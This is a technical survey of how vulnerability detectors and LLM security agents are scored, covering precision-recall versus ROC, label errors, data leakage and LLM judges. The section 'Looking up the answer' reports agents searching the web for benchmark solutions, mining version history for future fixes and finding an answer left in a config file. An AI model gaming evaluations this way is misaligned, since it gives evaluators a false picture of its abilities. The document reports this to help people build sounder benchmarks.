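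In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) recommend the precision–recall curve over the ROC curve when positives are rare. They simulated a detector on 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. The ROC curve was the same in both cases. At one point on it, the detector found 500 positives in each set but raised 160 false alarms in the balanced set and 1,600 in the larger one, so precision fell from about 75% to about 25%. Only the precision–recall curve showed this drop.

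They also tested real tools that search genomes for the genes of small RNA molecules. In one test set, 0.8% of the candidates were such genes. The tool with the best ROC area, 0.886, had a precision–recall area of only 0.054, while another tool had a lower ROC area, 0.772, but a higher precision–recall area, 0.106. Random ranking gives a precision–recall area equal to the base rate, here 0.008, so even 0.054 is well above chance. Comparing precision–recall areas from sets with different base rates is meaningless because their baselines differ. VulValidate didn't publish the precision–recall area for the merged benchmark, where the baseline would be about 0.03.

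*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the common claim that the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) is better than AUROC for comparing models whenever positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that made the claim, 167 of them without a citation.

Their argument starts from the error rate that each area averages. The rate is measured once for every flaw, with the threshold set so that it just catches that flaw. The ROC area is one minus the average false positive rate, and the precision–recall area is one minus the average false discovery rate. The false discovery rate divides the false alarms by the number of functions flagged so far, so a mistake near the top of the list, where few have been flagged, weighs more.

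For example, suppose a detector ranks ten functions and places the two vulnerable ones second and eighth. The ROC area is 0.56, and the precision–recall area, calculated as the average precision at the two vulnerable functions, is 0.38. Moving either vulnerable function up one place raises the ROC area to 0.63. Moving the higher one to first raises the precision–recall area to 0.63, but moving the lower one to seventh raises it only to 0.39.

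McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between the precision–recall area and the ROC area should depend on how the model will be used, not on how rare positives are. They recommend the precision–recall area when false alarms are a serious problem and users act only on the top of the ranked list. They prefer the ROC area when nobody knows how the model will be used, or when missed cases are a serious problem, because improvements lower down the list then matter.

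They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the precision–recall area favours improvements in groups where positives are common. They are concerned with fairness between groups of people, but the measure could favour some software projects in the same way. In Real-Vul, for example, a better ranking of the functions in JasPer, the project with by far the highest share of vulnerable code, could dominate the overall area.

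The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier focus mainly on what a reader can learn from a plot. McDermott and colleagues accept that a precision–recall curve can be more informative to look at, but they object to treating the area under it as an automatically better score.

Advocates of MCC have taken different positions on the curves. Chicco and Jurman (2020) advised checking the areas under both curves when no threshold is available, and focusing on precision–recall. Cao, Chicco and Hoffman (2020), in *The MCC-F1 curve*, called both kinds of analysis misleading on imbalanced data and proposed plotting MCC against F1 at every threshold. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, object that the ROC area doesn't measure precision and includes thresholds at which the classifier performs badly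 on both classes. Both objections apply to CodeT5's ROC area of 0.91. But MCC at one threshold can't show whether a different threshold would suit a user better.

### PrimeVul's Vulnerability Detection Score

Ding and colleagues designed their Vulnerability Detection Score around the number of false alarms that developers can tolerate. The score is the share of vulnerable functions a detector misses when its threshold is set to flag at most 0.5% of safe functions, so a lower score is better.

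On PrimeVul's test set, the limit allows 126 false alarms among 25,216 safe functions. CodeBERT, the best of the five fine-tuned models, found 78 of the 695 flaws and missed 88.8%. The other four missed between 89% and 92%. On Big-Vul, StarCoder2 had the highest F1 of the five, 68.3%, but missed 69.1% of the flaws under the limit. CodeGen2.5 had a slightly lower F1 but missed fewer flaws, 61.7%.

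The merged benchmark has no published Vulnerability Detection Scores, but the other results give lower bounds. LineVul missed 83% of the flaws with a false positive rate of about 0.6%. A stricter threshold can only make it miss more, so LineVul's score must be at least 83%. By the same reasoning, CodeT5's is at least 60%.

Whether a false positive rate limit of 0.5% is strict enough depends on the base rate, the share of functions that are vulnerable. By the precision formula, a detector that finds every flaw at this limit has 86% precision when 3% of functions are vulnerable, and about 17% when 0.1% are. If it finds only 11% of the flaws, as CodeBERT did, those figures fall to about 40% and 2%. At a base rate of 0.1%, even a detector that finds every flaw needs a limit of about 0.1% for half its alarms to be real. Ding and colleagues made the limit adjustable and say the acceptable value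 may vary.

### Getting a graded score from an agent

The Vulnerability Detection Score and both curves need a score for each case, so that evaluators can adjust the threshold. Many LLM agents only answer "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", which gives a single point on each curve. Ding and colleagues report no Vulnerability Detection Score for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which they tested only on matched pairs to save money.

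Discarding alarms at random can bring a detector within the false positive limit, but it lowers recall by the same proportion. On the Deception Benchmark, Claude Opus 5 with the proof-of-exploit prompt caught 83% of the flaws and flagged 25% of the safe code. Keeping a random one in fifty of its alarms would cut the false positive rate to 0.5% and recall to under 2%. Retaining more recall at that limit requires a score that identifies which alarms to keep, which a single pair of recall and false positive rates does not provide.

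Repeated runs can provide a score. If an agent examines each case five times, the number of runs that flag it is a score from 0 to 5. Requiring a higher score removes false alarms that appear in only some runs, but not those that appear in every run. If the agent flags 2% of safe functions every time, the false positive rate can't go below 2%, even if a team accepts only unanimous alarms. Five runs also cost five times as much as one.

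The agent could instead state its confidence as a number. For ranking, the number doesn't have to be an accurate probability, as long as real flaws tend to get higher values. But if the agent gives "90" to hundreds of cases, no threshold can separate them. Saito and Rehmsmeier show that such ties leave part of the curve undetermined, and plotting software usually draws an average or a lower bound. A benchmark would have to test whether the stated numbers rank cases better than the verdicts alone.

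A ROC area computed from yes-or-no verdicts isn't comparable with one computed from scores. The verdicts give only one point on the plot, and joining it to the bottom-left and top-right corners with straight lines gives an area equal to balanced accuracy. For CodeT5, that area would be 0.69, compared with 0.91 from the same detector's scores.

### Expected cost per case

None of these measures includes what an error costs a particular user. Let m be the cost of a missed flaw, a the cost of a false alarm and p the base rate:

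Expected cost per case = p(1 − R)m + (1 − p)Fa

Only the ratio of m to a matters when choosing between detectors. For 10,000 functions from the merged benchmark, with a set to 1, the costs are:

| Choice | Cost |
|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 207m + 168 |
| LineVul | 285m + 61 |
| Flag nothing | 343m |
| Flag everything | 9,657 |

CodeT5 is better than flagging nothing or flagging everything if a missed flaw does between about 1.2 and 46 times as much harm as a false alarm. Above that range, it is better to have people read all the code. LineVul, at its fixed threshold, is the best choice only if a missed flaw does between about 1.1 and 1.4 times as much harm as a false alarm.

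Few teams know m. A false alarm mostly takes up an analyst's time, but the harm from a missed flaw ranges from none to a breach. The formula also leaves out the time spent confirming real flaws. Still, it turns a vague preference for recall into a number that people can debate. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe cost curves, which plot expected cost over many combinations of costs and base rates for users who are unsure of both.

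### Three users

Suppose a team wants a detector to block code changes automatically, and one of the 1,000 changed functions the team merges each week is vulnerable. At CodeT5's published threshold, the detector would wrongly block about 17 functions a week and catch the flaw about 40% of the time, and people would soon switch it off. PrimeVul's false positive limit of 0.5% would still allow five wrong blocks a week. If the team will accept only one, the right measure is the share of flaws missed at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Measuring a rate that low requires many safe functions. The merged benchmark's test set has about 52,000, so a 0.1% rate corresponds to about 52 false alarms, which is enough for a usable estimate.

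A team triaging dependency alerts would otherwise review every alert by hand, so it can tolerate many more false alarms, and expected cost is the natural measure. The VEX-Bench results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 can be converted to 100 alerts of which 8 are real, the share that Zhou and colleagues found:

| Per 100 alerts | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real, flagged | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Real, dismissed | 1.0 | 2.2 |
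| False alarms | 10.4 | 3.5 |

Opus finds 1.2 more real problems than GPT-5.5 but raises about 7 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if dismissing a real problem is worse than doing about six needless reviews. At half an hour each, six reviews take roughly three hours. Most teams would probably consider missing an exploitable flaw worse than that and choose Opus, even though GPT-5.5 has the higher accuracy. The false alarm rates come from only 53 unaffected cases, so the team should repeat the calculation on its own past alerts.

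A researcher looking for unknown flaws has time to read 100 of the 50,000 functions in a codebase. If 50 functions are vulnerable, CodeT5 would flag about 20 of them along with about 870 safe ones. Reading 100 of the flagged functions at random would turn up about two flaws, compared with a one-in-ten chance of finding any by reading 100 functions from the whole codebase. The researcher would do better to start with the functions that CodeT5 scores highest, so the most relevant measure is precision among the top 100. The area under the precision–recall curve is the closest common substitute, since it gives most weight to the top of the list. If the researcher also has a tool that can automatically try to trigger each suspected flaw, false alarms take up little of the researcher's time, and recall matters more.

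## How label errors, duplicates and small samples distort a score

Real benchmarks contain wrong labels and inexact counts, which the measures described so far do not account for. Both problems get worse when positives are rare.

### A perfect detector on imperfect labels

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 functions, 296 of them labelled "vulnerable", as in the merged benchmark from *VulValidate*, and 1% of the 9,704 functions labelled safe contain an unreported flaw. A detector that makes no mistakes would flag the 296 functions labelled vulnerable and the 97 mislabelled ones. The benchmark would count those 97 as false alarms, so the detector's measured precision would be 296 / 393, or 75%. In a balanced set of the same size, the same 1% error rate would lower measured precision by only one percentage point.

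Functions wrongly labeled vulnerable lower recall instead. VulValidate reached a decision on 9,142 of Big-Vul's vulnerable labels and confirmed 48% of those. At that rate, only 143 of the 296 functions are vulnerable. The perfect detector marks the other 153 as not vulnerable, and the benchmark counts them as misses.

| Label errors | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
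| 1% of safe labels wrong | 75% | 100% |
| 52% of vulnerable labels wrong | 100% | 48% |
| Both | 60% | 48% |

PrimeVul's Vulnerability Detection Score is even more sensitive to hidden flaws, because it allows false alarms on at most 0.5% of functions labelled safe. If 1% of those functions are actually vulnerable, the perfect detector would have to drop about half of its alarms to stay within the limit. It cannot distinguish hidden flaws from recorded ones, so it would also miss about half of the recorded flaws.

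The 1% is only an illustration. Audits have concentrated on the vulnerable labels, so nobody knows how many flaws the safe ones hide.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, simple algebra can undo their effect. Let a be the share of "vulnerable" labels that are right, and b the share of "safe" labels that hide a flaw. R and F are the detector's true recall and false positive rate, and R* and F* are the values measured against the labels. The measured values are mixtures of the true ones:

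R* = aR + (1 − a)F

F* = bR + (1 − b)F

Solving for R and F gives:

R = [(1 − b)R* − (1 − a)F*] / (a − b)

F = (aF* − bR*) / (a − b)

Suppose a detector's measured recall is 40% and its measured false positive rate is 2% on the 10,000 functions, with a = 48% and b = 1%. Its true recall is then 82% and its true false positive rate is 1.2%. Its true precision is about 63%, compared with a measured 38%.

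The method assumes that the detector's chance of flagging a function depends only on whether the function is really vulnerable, not on its label. This is often false for a detector trained on labels with the same kinds of error. LineVul had 81% recall on Big-Vul's original labels, which the formula converts to a "true" recall of nearly 170% when a = 48% and b = 0. LineVul had learned the labelling errors too, and VulValidate's results imply that it flagged at least 70% of the functions relabelled as safe but less than 1% of the other safe functions. The error is obvious here because recall can't exceed 100%, but a weaker dependence on the labels would produce a wrong number that looked plausible.

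The correction also needs good estimates of a and b. If reviewers check 300 functions labeled safe and find no flaws, b could still be as high as 1%. Checking that many took Risse and colleagues more than 150 hours. Dividing by a − b magnifies any sampling error, and with the values above it roughly doubles the margin of error on recall.

### How much 22 positives can show

Even with perfect labels, a benchmark is a sample, and another sample would have given a different score. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For k successes in n cases, one good formula is the Wilson interval:

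(k + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √[k(n − k)/n + z²/4], with z = 1.96

In a typical run on VEX-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 found 19 of the 22 affected cases, a recall of 86%. The formula gives an interval of 67% to 95%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√[p(1 − p)/n], gives 72% to 101%. It is unsuitable for small samples with high scores because its upper limit can exceed 100%. GPT-5.5 found 16 of the 22, and its interval is 52% to 87%.

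Both models were tested on the same cases, so it is fairer to compare them only on the cases where they disagreed. Even if Opus found everything that GPT-5.5 found and three more, two equally good models that disagreed on three cases would split them three to nothing a quarter of the time by chance.

Shi and colleagues report each score with a standard deviation over three runs, such as 87.9 ± 6.9 for Opus's recall. This measures only how much the model's answers vary between runs on the same 22 affected cases, so it is not a confidence interval. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found 9 of the 22 in every run, so its recall was 40.9 ± 0.0, but the confidence interval for 9 out of 22 is 23% to 61%. More runs on the same cases would not narrow that interval. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the 75 cases come from only 35 projects, and cases from the same project tend to resemble one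 another.

Distinguishing a recall of 80% from one of 90% takes far more positives. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each detector needs about 200 positives if the two are tested on separate cases. If both are tested on the same cases, between 75 and 200 are enough, depending on how much their misses overlap.

Finding 200 vulnerable functions takes a lot of work when they are rare. If 3% of functions are vulnerable, a random sample must contain about 6,700 functions to include that many, and at 0.1% it must contain 200,000. At half an hour per function, one person would need about 1.7 years of full-time work to review the first sample and 50 years to review the second.

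### Labelling where the flaws are

Stratified sampling reduces the amount of labeling needed. The team divides the code into groups (strata), labels more functions from the groups likely to contain flaws, and weights each result by the number of functions it represents.

Suppose a detector has flagged 1,000 functions in a codebase of 50,000. A second tool considers another 4,000 suspicious. The team can label 600 functions, and takes 200 at random from each group:

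| Group | Functions | Labelled | Flaws found | Each stands for | Estimated flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 1,000 | 200 | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Not flagged, but suspicious | 4,000 | 200 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| The rest | 45,000 | 200 | 0 | 225 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 400 / 500, or 80%. Without the weights, it would have been 80 / 85, or 94%, because the sample heavily overrepresents flagged functions. The detector's precision is 40%, with a confidence interval of 33% to 47%. A simple random sample of 600 would have contained only about 12 flagged functions and 6 flaws.

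The group in the last row could still contain many flaws, even though the team found none in the 200 functions it checked. The true rate could be up to about 1.5%, which would mean 675 undetected flaws and a recall of only 34%. To lower that limit to 50 flaws, the team would have to check about 2,700 functions in the group and still find none. That is far fewer than the 20,000 functions it would take to find 200 flaws by random sampling. Stratified sampling therefore makes precision easy to measure, but recall still takes a fair amount of work unless a team has good reason to believe that this large group contains almost no flaws.

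### Copies

Developers copy code between projects, and datasets often include the same function several times. If one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data, a detector can get the answer right by recognising the text.

Ding and colleagues found that 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in CVEfixes also appeared in the training data, ignoring differences in spacing. The figure was 12.7% for Big-Vul, 3.3% for DiverseVul and 0.6% for Devign. Some copies remained in DiverseVul because its makers' duplicate check treated functions that differed only in spacing as different. Other counts, which also include duplicates within the training set or within the test set, are much higher. *OpenAnt* cites a finding that between 17% and 99% of the samples in common vulnerability datasets were duplicates.

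If 18.9% of a test set is copied from the training data, a detector that recognises every copy and finds half of the flaws in new code has a recall of 0.189 + 0.811 × 0.5, or about 59% instead of 50%. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect in *Chasing Shadows*. They fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small code model, on Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, and deliberately added part of each test set to the training data. Leaking a fifth of the test set raised F1 by 8 to 11 points, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the leak.

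Identical functions can also have opposite labels. VulValidate compared the functions in Big-Vul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul after removing comments and standardizing whitespace. Of 25,807 distinct functions labelled vulnerable, 2,707 (10.5%) also appeared with the label "safe", most of them in a different dataset. A detector that reads only the function gives both copies the same answer, so it is always marked wrong on one of them.

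Some of these conflicts probably arise because flaws can go undiscovered for years. A function may be labelled safe because an early fix left it unchanged, and the same text may then be labelled vulnerable when a later fix corrects a flaw that was already there. Such cases would be direct evidence that some functions labelled safe are flawed, although in other conflicts the vulnerable label is the wrong one.

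### Splitting by date

Removing exact copies does not stop a random split from putting the repaired version of a function in the training data and the vulnerable version in the test data. The split can also place functions that developers repaired together in different sets. One QEMU commit fixed the same mistake in several functions in the same way, so training on some of them helps a detector find the mistake in the rest.

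Ding and colleagues therefore sorted PrimeVul by commit date, used the oldest 80% for training and the newest 10% for testing, and kept functions from the same commit together. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025) sorted by date within each CWE type, so that rare types appear in both training and test data. But the cut-off date then differs between types, so a detector may train on code newer than some of its test cases.

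Szolnoki and Antal (2026), in *JavaVulBench*, show how much the choice of split can matter. They trained the same four models on about 30,600 Java methods, divided at random, by project or by date. F1 scores were:

| Model | Random | By project | By date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 44.6% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 34.3% | 25.6% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 34.1% | 6.2% | 33.5% |
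| CodeBERT | 42.2% | 0% | 0% |

Every model scored highest on the random split, but the size of the drop on the other splits varied. DeepSeek-Coder's score barely fell when the data was split by date, but fell almost to zero when it was split by project. CodeBERT's zeros are partly an artefact of the default threshold, at which it flagged nothing. It ranked the methods in the project split as well as UniXcoder did, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.347 against 0.346. Near-copies don't seem to be the main reason for the drops, because removing methods that shared at least 80% of their content left the split essentially unchanged. The models more likely learned patterns specific to particular projects.

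A fall in score on newer code can have other causes too. Li and colleagues collected 646 vulnerable functions from commits made between October 2023 and October 2024, after their models' training cut-offs. Five small models fine-tuned on PrimeVul lost 5.9 points of balanced accuracy on the new set, and the team concluded that the models generalise poorly. But they labelled every changed function in the new set vulnerable, without PrimeVul's stricter rules. Average recall fell from 75% to 58%, while the average false positive rate improved from 26% to 21%. By the correction formula, wrong labels on about a third of the new positives could explain the whole fall in recall. Hand audits of other collections labelled this way found error rates at least that high.

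### From 68% to 3%

The best-known example of a collapsing score dates from 2024, when Ding and colleagues tested StarCoder2 on Big-Vul and on PrimeVul:

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | Big-Vul | 68.26% |
| Big-Vul | PrimeVul | 3.09% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.05% |

They concluded that older benchmarks greatly overestimate what such models can do. That is probably right, but the 65-point fall has no single cause, because the two test sets differ in their labels, duplicates, share of positives, code and how they were split.

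About 5.8% of the functions in Big-Vul are labeled vulnerable, against 2.7% in PrimeVul's test set. If StarCoder2's recall and false positive rate had stayed the same, the lower share alone would have reduced its F1 to about 56%. Removing the 12.7% of vulnerable test functions that were copies would have lowered it by another two or three points. By these estimates, the two changes together explain less than a quarter of the fall in F1.

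Label errors probably account for much of the rest. When VulValidate rescored a CodeT5 model on corrected Big-Vul labels without retraining it, F1 fell from 88% to 61%, though some test cases also changed. Reproducing Big-Vul's labelling errors raises a model's score when it is trained and tested on that dataset, but not when it is tested on PrimeVul.

The 3.09% F1 also reflects a mismatch between the two datasets. The published scores imply that the model trained on Big-Vul flagged only 83 of PrimeVul's 25,911 test functions, and that 12 of those 83 were vulnerable. Training on PrimeVul instead raised F1 by 15 points to 18.05%, which is a better guide to how hard PrimeVul was for this model. To separate the causes, researchers would have to change one thing at a time. Even then, the size of each effect would depend on the order of the changes, because wrong training labels barely lower the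 score as long as the test set contains the same errors.

### Flaws the model has read about

Large language models add another kind of leakage, because most CVEs, fixes and public benchmarks are on the web and may be in the models' training data. Evertz and colleagues judged that data leakage affected 57% of 72 papers on LLMs and security, though the effect of leakage is harder to establish than the risk.

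The largest effects come from experiments that leak the answers on purpose. In *RustMizan* (2026), models fine-tuned on the test cases scored higher on detection. Rewriting the code reduced their advantage in locating the faulty line, but the contaminated Qwen models still detected flaws with high accuracy. OpenAnt also cites pass rates up to 4.9 times higher on leaked samples in general software engineering benchmarks.

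Attempts to find memorised answers in ordinary models have mostly failed. Evertz and colleagues gave seven models the first half of each of 100 commit messages and 100 functions from PrimeVul, along with the project's name and the commit's identifier. No model completed any of them, even approximately. Shi and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to complete 19 of the pull requests behind VEX-Bench. They got one match in 38 attempts, and in that case the text only repeated the title. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), three models saw only the names of OWASP Benchmark cases and guessed their labels with 50% to 52% accuracy.

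These probes can miss vaguer memories. A model might know that a certain parser once had an overflow but be unable to recite the function or the fix. Comparing scores on flaws from before and after a model's training cut-off would catch this, and so far the differences have been small. *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (2026) reports a slight drop for LLM-based detectors on newer CVEs. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) found no significant difference in how often models reasoned wrongly. On JavaVulBench, GPT-4o's F1 was 48.8% on all the cases it was given and 52.8% on the newer ones, while DeepSeek-V3's went from 30.2% to 28.6%.

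The samples are often too small to rule out a moderate effect. Szolnoki and Antal tested each of these models on 200 methods. For Claude Sonnet 4, which has the latest cut-off, only about 80 of those methods would be new, and perhaps 14 of the 80 would be vulnerable.

A CVE's presence in the training data does not reliably show that the model has memorised anything useful. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) found no measurable gain on CVEs that also appeared in the models' fine-tuning data. For the overlapping CVEs that the researchers verified, the training data did not contain the vulnerable function used in the test.

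Familiarity with a project may matter more than memory of a particular flaw. *CVE-Factory* (2026) reports that models did worse at repairing flaws disclosed after their release, mainly because they knew the projects less well. Qwen3-Coder took 10.3 steps on average to make its first successful edit, up from 6.4. Familiarity also seems to help with general bug reports. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) notes a study in which models, given only the text of a report, named the faulty file in up to 76% of cases from SWE-bench Verified, a popular public benchmark, and in up to 53% from other projects. Relying on this kind of knowledge is less clearly cheating, because a detector that knows the Linux kernel well will also know it in real use. But its score is a poor guide to how it will perform on a company's private code.

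### Looking up the answer

An agent with web access can look up a benchmark's solutions even when the benchmark is newer than the model, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. In CAISI's tests, agents searched the web for solutions to Cybench's hacking challenges, and on SWE-bench Verified they downloaded later versions of the software, which contained the fix.

Such successes were rare in the logs that CAISI examined (at least 0.3% for Cybench and at least 0.1% for SWE-bench Verified). CAISI also cites a test by the company Scale AI that found a larger effect, in which blocking a single website that hosts many benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%. That test did not concern vulnerability detection, for which no comparable measurement seems to exist.

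*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) found that none of the benchmarks it surveyed cut off network access, although a web search for an old flaw leads to the fix. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) reports the same problem with security benchmarks in general. Cutting off the network would be simple for a test on isolated functions, but VEX-Bench's agents have to read the public advisory, so they would need a saved copy.

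### Defences and their limits

Testing on flaws disclosed after a model's training cut-off is the most obvious protection against memorised answers, but newer models leave fewer such flaws to test on. *Beyond Passing Tests* lists cut-offs as late as June 2026, which leaves only a few months of usable cases, and several Chinese developers state no cut-off. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) used flaws disclosed in September and October 2025 and assumed, but could not confirm, that the models' training data ended in the first half of that year. A few months also yield few expert-labelled positives, so scores on the cleanest test sets tend to have the widest confidence intervals.

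Developers may publish a fix months before the CVE appears, so a model may have been trained on the fix for a "new" vulnerability. Sorting by the date of the fixing commit is safer than sorting by the CVE's publication date, as JavaVulBench does.

When testing agents, benchmark makers also have to remove answers from the test environment. Shi and colleagues deleted each project's version history, which would have shown later changes. Agents on SWE-bench Verified had used version history to find information about future versions. Agents also found the solution to a Cybench challenge in a configuration file where CAISI had left it.

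Withholding the labels prevents a model from memorizing them or looking them up, as long as the answers can't be worked out from public sources. None of the 75 pull requests behind VEX-Bench contains the annotators' verdict. But the benchmark's public release is meant to include the labels, so anyone who runs it from now on will have to block access to them, and future models may be trained on them. AWS keeps the labels of its Deception Benchmark secret, which should keep them useful for longer, but outsiders can't check them for errors.

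## Scoring written reports on whole repositories

A detector that searches a whole repository returns written findings about code locations it chose itself. There is no fixed list of safe cases, so accuracy and the false positive rate are undefined until somebody decides what counts as a case.

Suppose such a detector audits the dating site, which has 5,000 functions and 200,000 lines, and returns 12 findings, 2 right and 10 wrong. Its false positive rate is about 0.2% if each function counts as a case and 0.005% if each line does. Neither unit is natural, since one function can hold several flaws and one flaw can span several functions.

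Recall on the flaws already known in the repository and the false discovery rate (here 10 of 12, or 83%) can both be calculated without a count of safe code.

Recall is calculated over flaws and the false discovery rate over findings, so scoring is harder when a detector reports the same flaw five times. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) solves this by pairing findings with flaws. An LLM first lists every known flaw that each finding might describe. An algorithm then picks the largest possible set of one-to-one pairs, so each flaw is credited at most once and any further findings about it count as duplicates. For example, if finding A could describe flaw 1 or flaw 2, and finding B only flaw 1, the algorithm pairs A with 2 and B with 1, and the detector gets credit for both flaws.

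### Matching a finding to a known flaw

To calculate recall, someone has to decide whether a finding describes a known flaw. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ChainVul*, a collection of 1,000 flaws in C and C++ projects, sort the rules that benchmarks use into four types:

- Any alarm on the vulnerable code counts as a match.
- The finding must name the right file, function or line.
- It must name the right type of flaw, usually as a CWE number.
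- Its explanation must agree with a reference explanation.

One of their examples shows how a finding can pass the first three rules and still describe the wrong flaw. A function that fetches message headers from a news server calls a helper function to allocate memory for a list of messages. If the list is empty, the helper returns a null pointer, an address that points to nothing. The first function then uses the pointer without checking it, which can crash the program. The fix adds a check right after the call to the helper.

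One of the lines that uses the message list also uses an unrelated pointer, which might be null too. If a detector reports a null pointer error on this line because of the unrelated pointer, its report gives the right file, function, line and CWE type. But a developer who followed the report would add a check on that pointer and leave the known flaw in place.

The fourth rule can be too strict. A detector may trace the flaw backwards from the crash while the reference explanation traces it forwards from the helper function, and an exact comparison would reject a correct answer.

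To avoid both problems, Sun and colleagues describe each flaw by a "root cause chain", which lists the statements that the flaw can't occur without and the conditions that link them. Together, these show where the dangerous value starts, how it travels and where it does harm. In the example, the helper returns a null pointer, the first function stores it, and one of two later lines uses it. A finding matches if it cites every listed statement and agrees with the conditions, whatever order its explanation follows. Read literally, the rule is still too strict here, because the chain lists both later lines. A finding that cited only one of them would fail, although either line can crash the program.

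An LLM extracted the chains. Three annotators checked 100 of them by hand. The conditions were right in 98, but on average the chains contained only 87.8% of the statements the annotators considered essential.

### How well LLM judges agree with people

An LLM usually does the matching as well, because people can't read thousands of reports. Three teams checked how often their LLM judge agreed with human reviewers.

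Sun and colleagues had people decide whether each of 400 reports, written by four models, described the target flaw. GPT-5.5's verdicts, made using the root cause chains, matched the human ones on 66% to 78% of the reports, depending on which model had written them. Accepting every report would have matched on 35% to 58%, which implies that fewer than half of the reports overall described the right flaw. GPT-5.5 did clearly better than that but was still wrong on more than a quarter of the reports. The four models ranked in the same order under human verdicts as under GPT-5.5's.

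In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) report much higher agreement. Their detector, Creed, reads one function at a time, infers the developer's assumptions and looks for conditions under which they fail. It returns a list of written findings, so scoring it raises the same problems as scoring an audit of a repository. GPT-5.4 judged each finding by comparing it with the CVE description, the commit message and the fix. Two doctoral students in security independently judged 50 randomly selected findings. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with GPT-5.4 on 48.

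That 96% is less impressive than it looks, because most findings match no known flaw. The five detectors in the study returned 912 findings and found 122 known flaws, counting a flaw once for each detector that found it. If about one finding in seven or eight is a match, a judge that rejected everything would match the human verdicts about 87% of the time. At that rate, a sample of 50 would contain about seven matches, and GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected two. It rarely accepted a false match; Liu and Böhme checked every match it had accepted and found one error. Recall scores from this judge are therefore slightly too low. For example, Creed was scored as finding 39 of 50 flaws, but two of its 11 misses were the judge's mistakes.

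Conde and colleagues tested their judge on 25 true findings and 25 false ones. With GPT-5.4 Mini, the judge misclassified about one of the 50 on average. The true findings all matched different flaws, so this test was probably easier than sorting an agent's real output, which contains duplicates and vague descriptions.

### Airbnb's test on its own flaws

Public CVEs reveal little about the flaws typical of one company's code, such as a missing permission check in an in-house framework. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), who work at Airbnb, built a test from flaws the company had confirmed and fixed. The flaws came from Airbnb's bug bounty programme, penetration tests by outside firms and its own security engineers. The researchers kept only flaws with a linked fix in the application's code. Permission flaws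 were heavily overrepresented, so the researchers sampled them separately from the rest.

A confirmed flaw must be in the code just before its fix is merged and gone just after. The researchers used this to build two sets of cases:

- The 49 repository states are snapshots from just before a fix. An LLM read the description of each flaw and checked whether it could detect the flaw in the snapshot but not in the fixed version. The researchers dropped cases without a clear result.
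- The 40 pull requests are the changes that introduced a flaw. An LLM proposed the likeliest change for each flaw and one of the researchers confirmed it. They dropped flaws that took several changes to create, for example when one change added the code and a later one switched it on.

The check on the snapshots probably makes that set easier, because it removes flaws that an LLM could not recognise even when told what to look for.

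Three models then worked as agents that could read files, list folders and search file names, without being told whether there was a flaw. GPT-5.5 labelled each case yes, no or unknown, according to whether acting on the agent's findings would have substantially mitigated the known flaw. The discovery rate is the share of cases labelled yes. After a first round, GPT-5.5 also read the failed attempts and revised the agents' instructions once.

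| Model | Pull requests, original prompt | Pull requests, revised prompt | Repository states, original prompt | Repository states, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 57.5% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 71.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 36.7% | 44.9% |

With the revised prompts, GPT-5.5 did best on pull requests, at 57% (95% confidence interval 42–72%), and Sonnet did best on repository states, at 69% (56–81%). Each figure comes from a single run. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found a significant difference only between GPT-5.5 and Opus on pull requests.

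The judge adds further uncertainty. GPT-5.5 graded its own findings as well as the other models', and the researchers did not check its verdicts against human judgments at scale. As judge, it answered "unknown" for seven of Sonnet's pull requests and for only one each of GPT-5.5's and Opus's. If Sonnet had found the flaw in all seven, it would have scored 50% with the original prompt, almost level with GPT-5.5.

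The instructions for repository states and pull requests differed, so the higher rates on repository states don't show that searching a repository is easier than reviewing a change. For pull requests, the prompt told agents to leave out doubtful findings, and Opus returned an empty list for 12 of the 40 without opening a file. For repository states, the prompt required a full audit and included worked examples of flaws common at Airbnb. It also gave the agent a fixed list of files to audit, which the paper elsewhere calls "modified files". If these were the files the fix changed, the list pointed the agent to roughly the right place, and an unguided search would probably find less.

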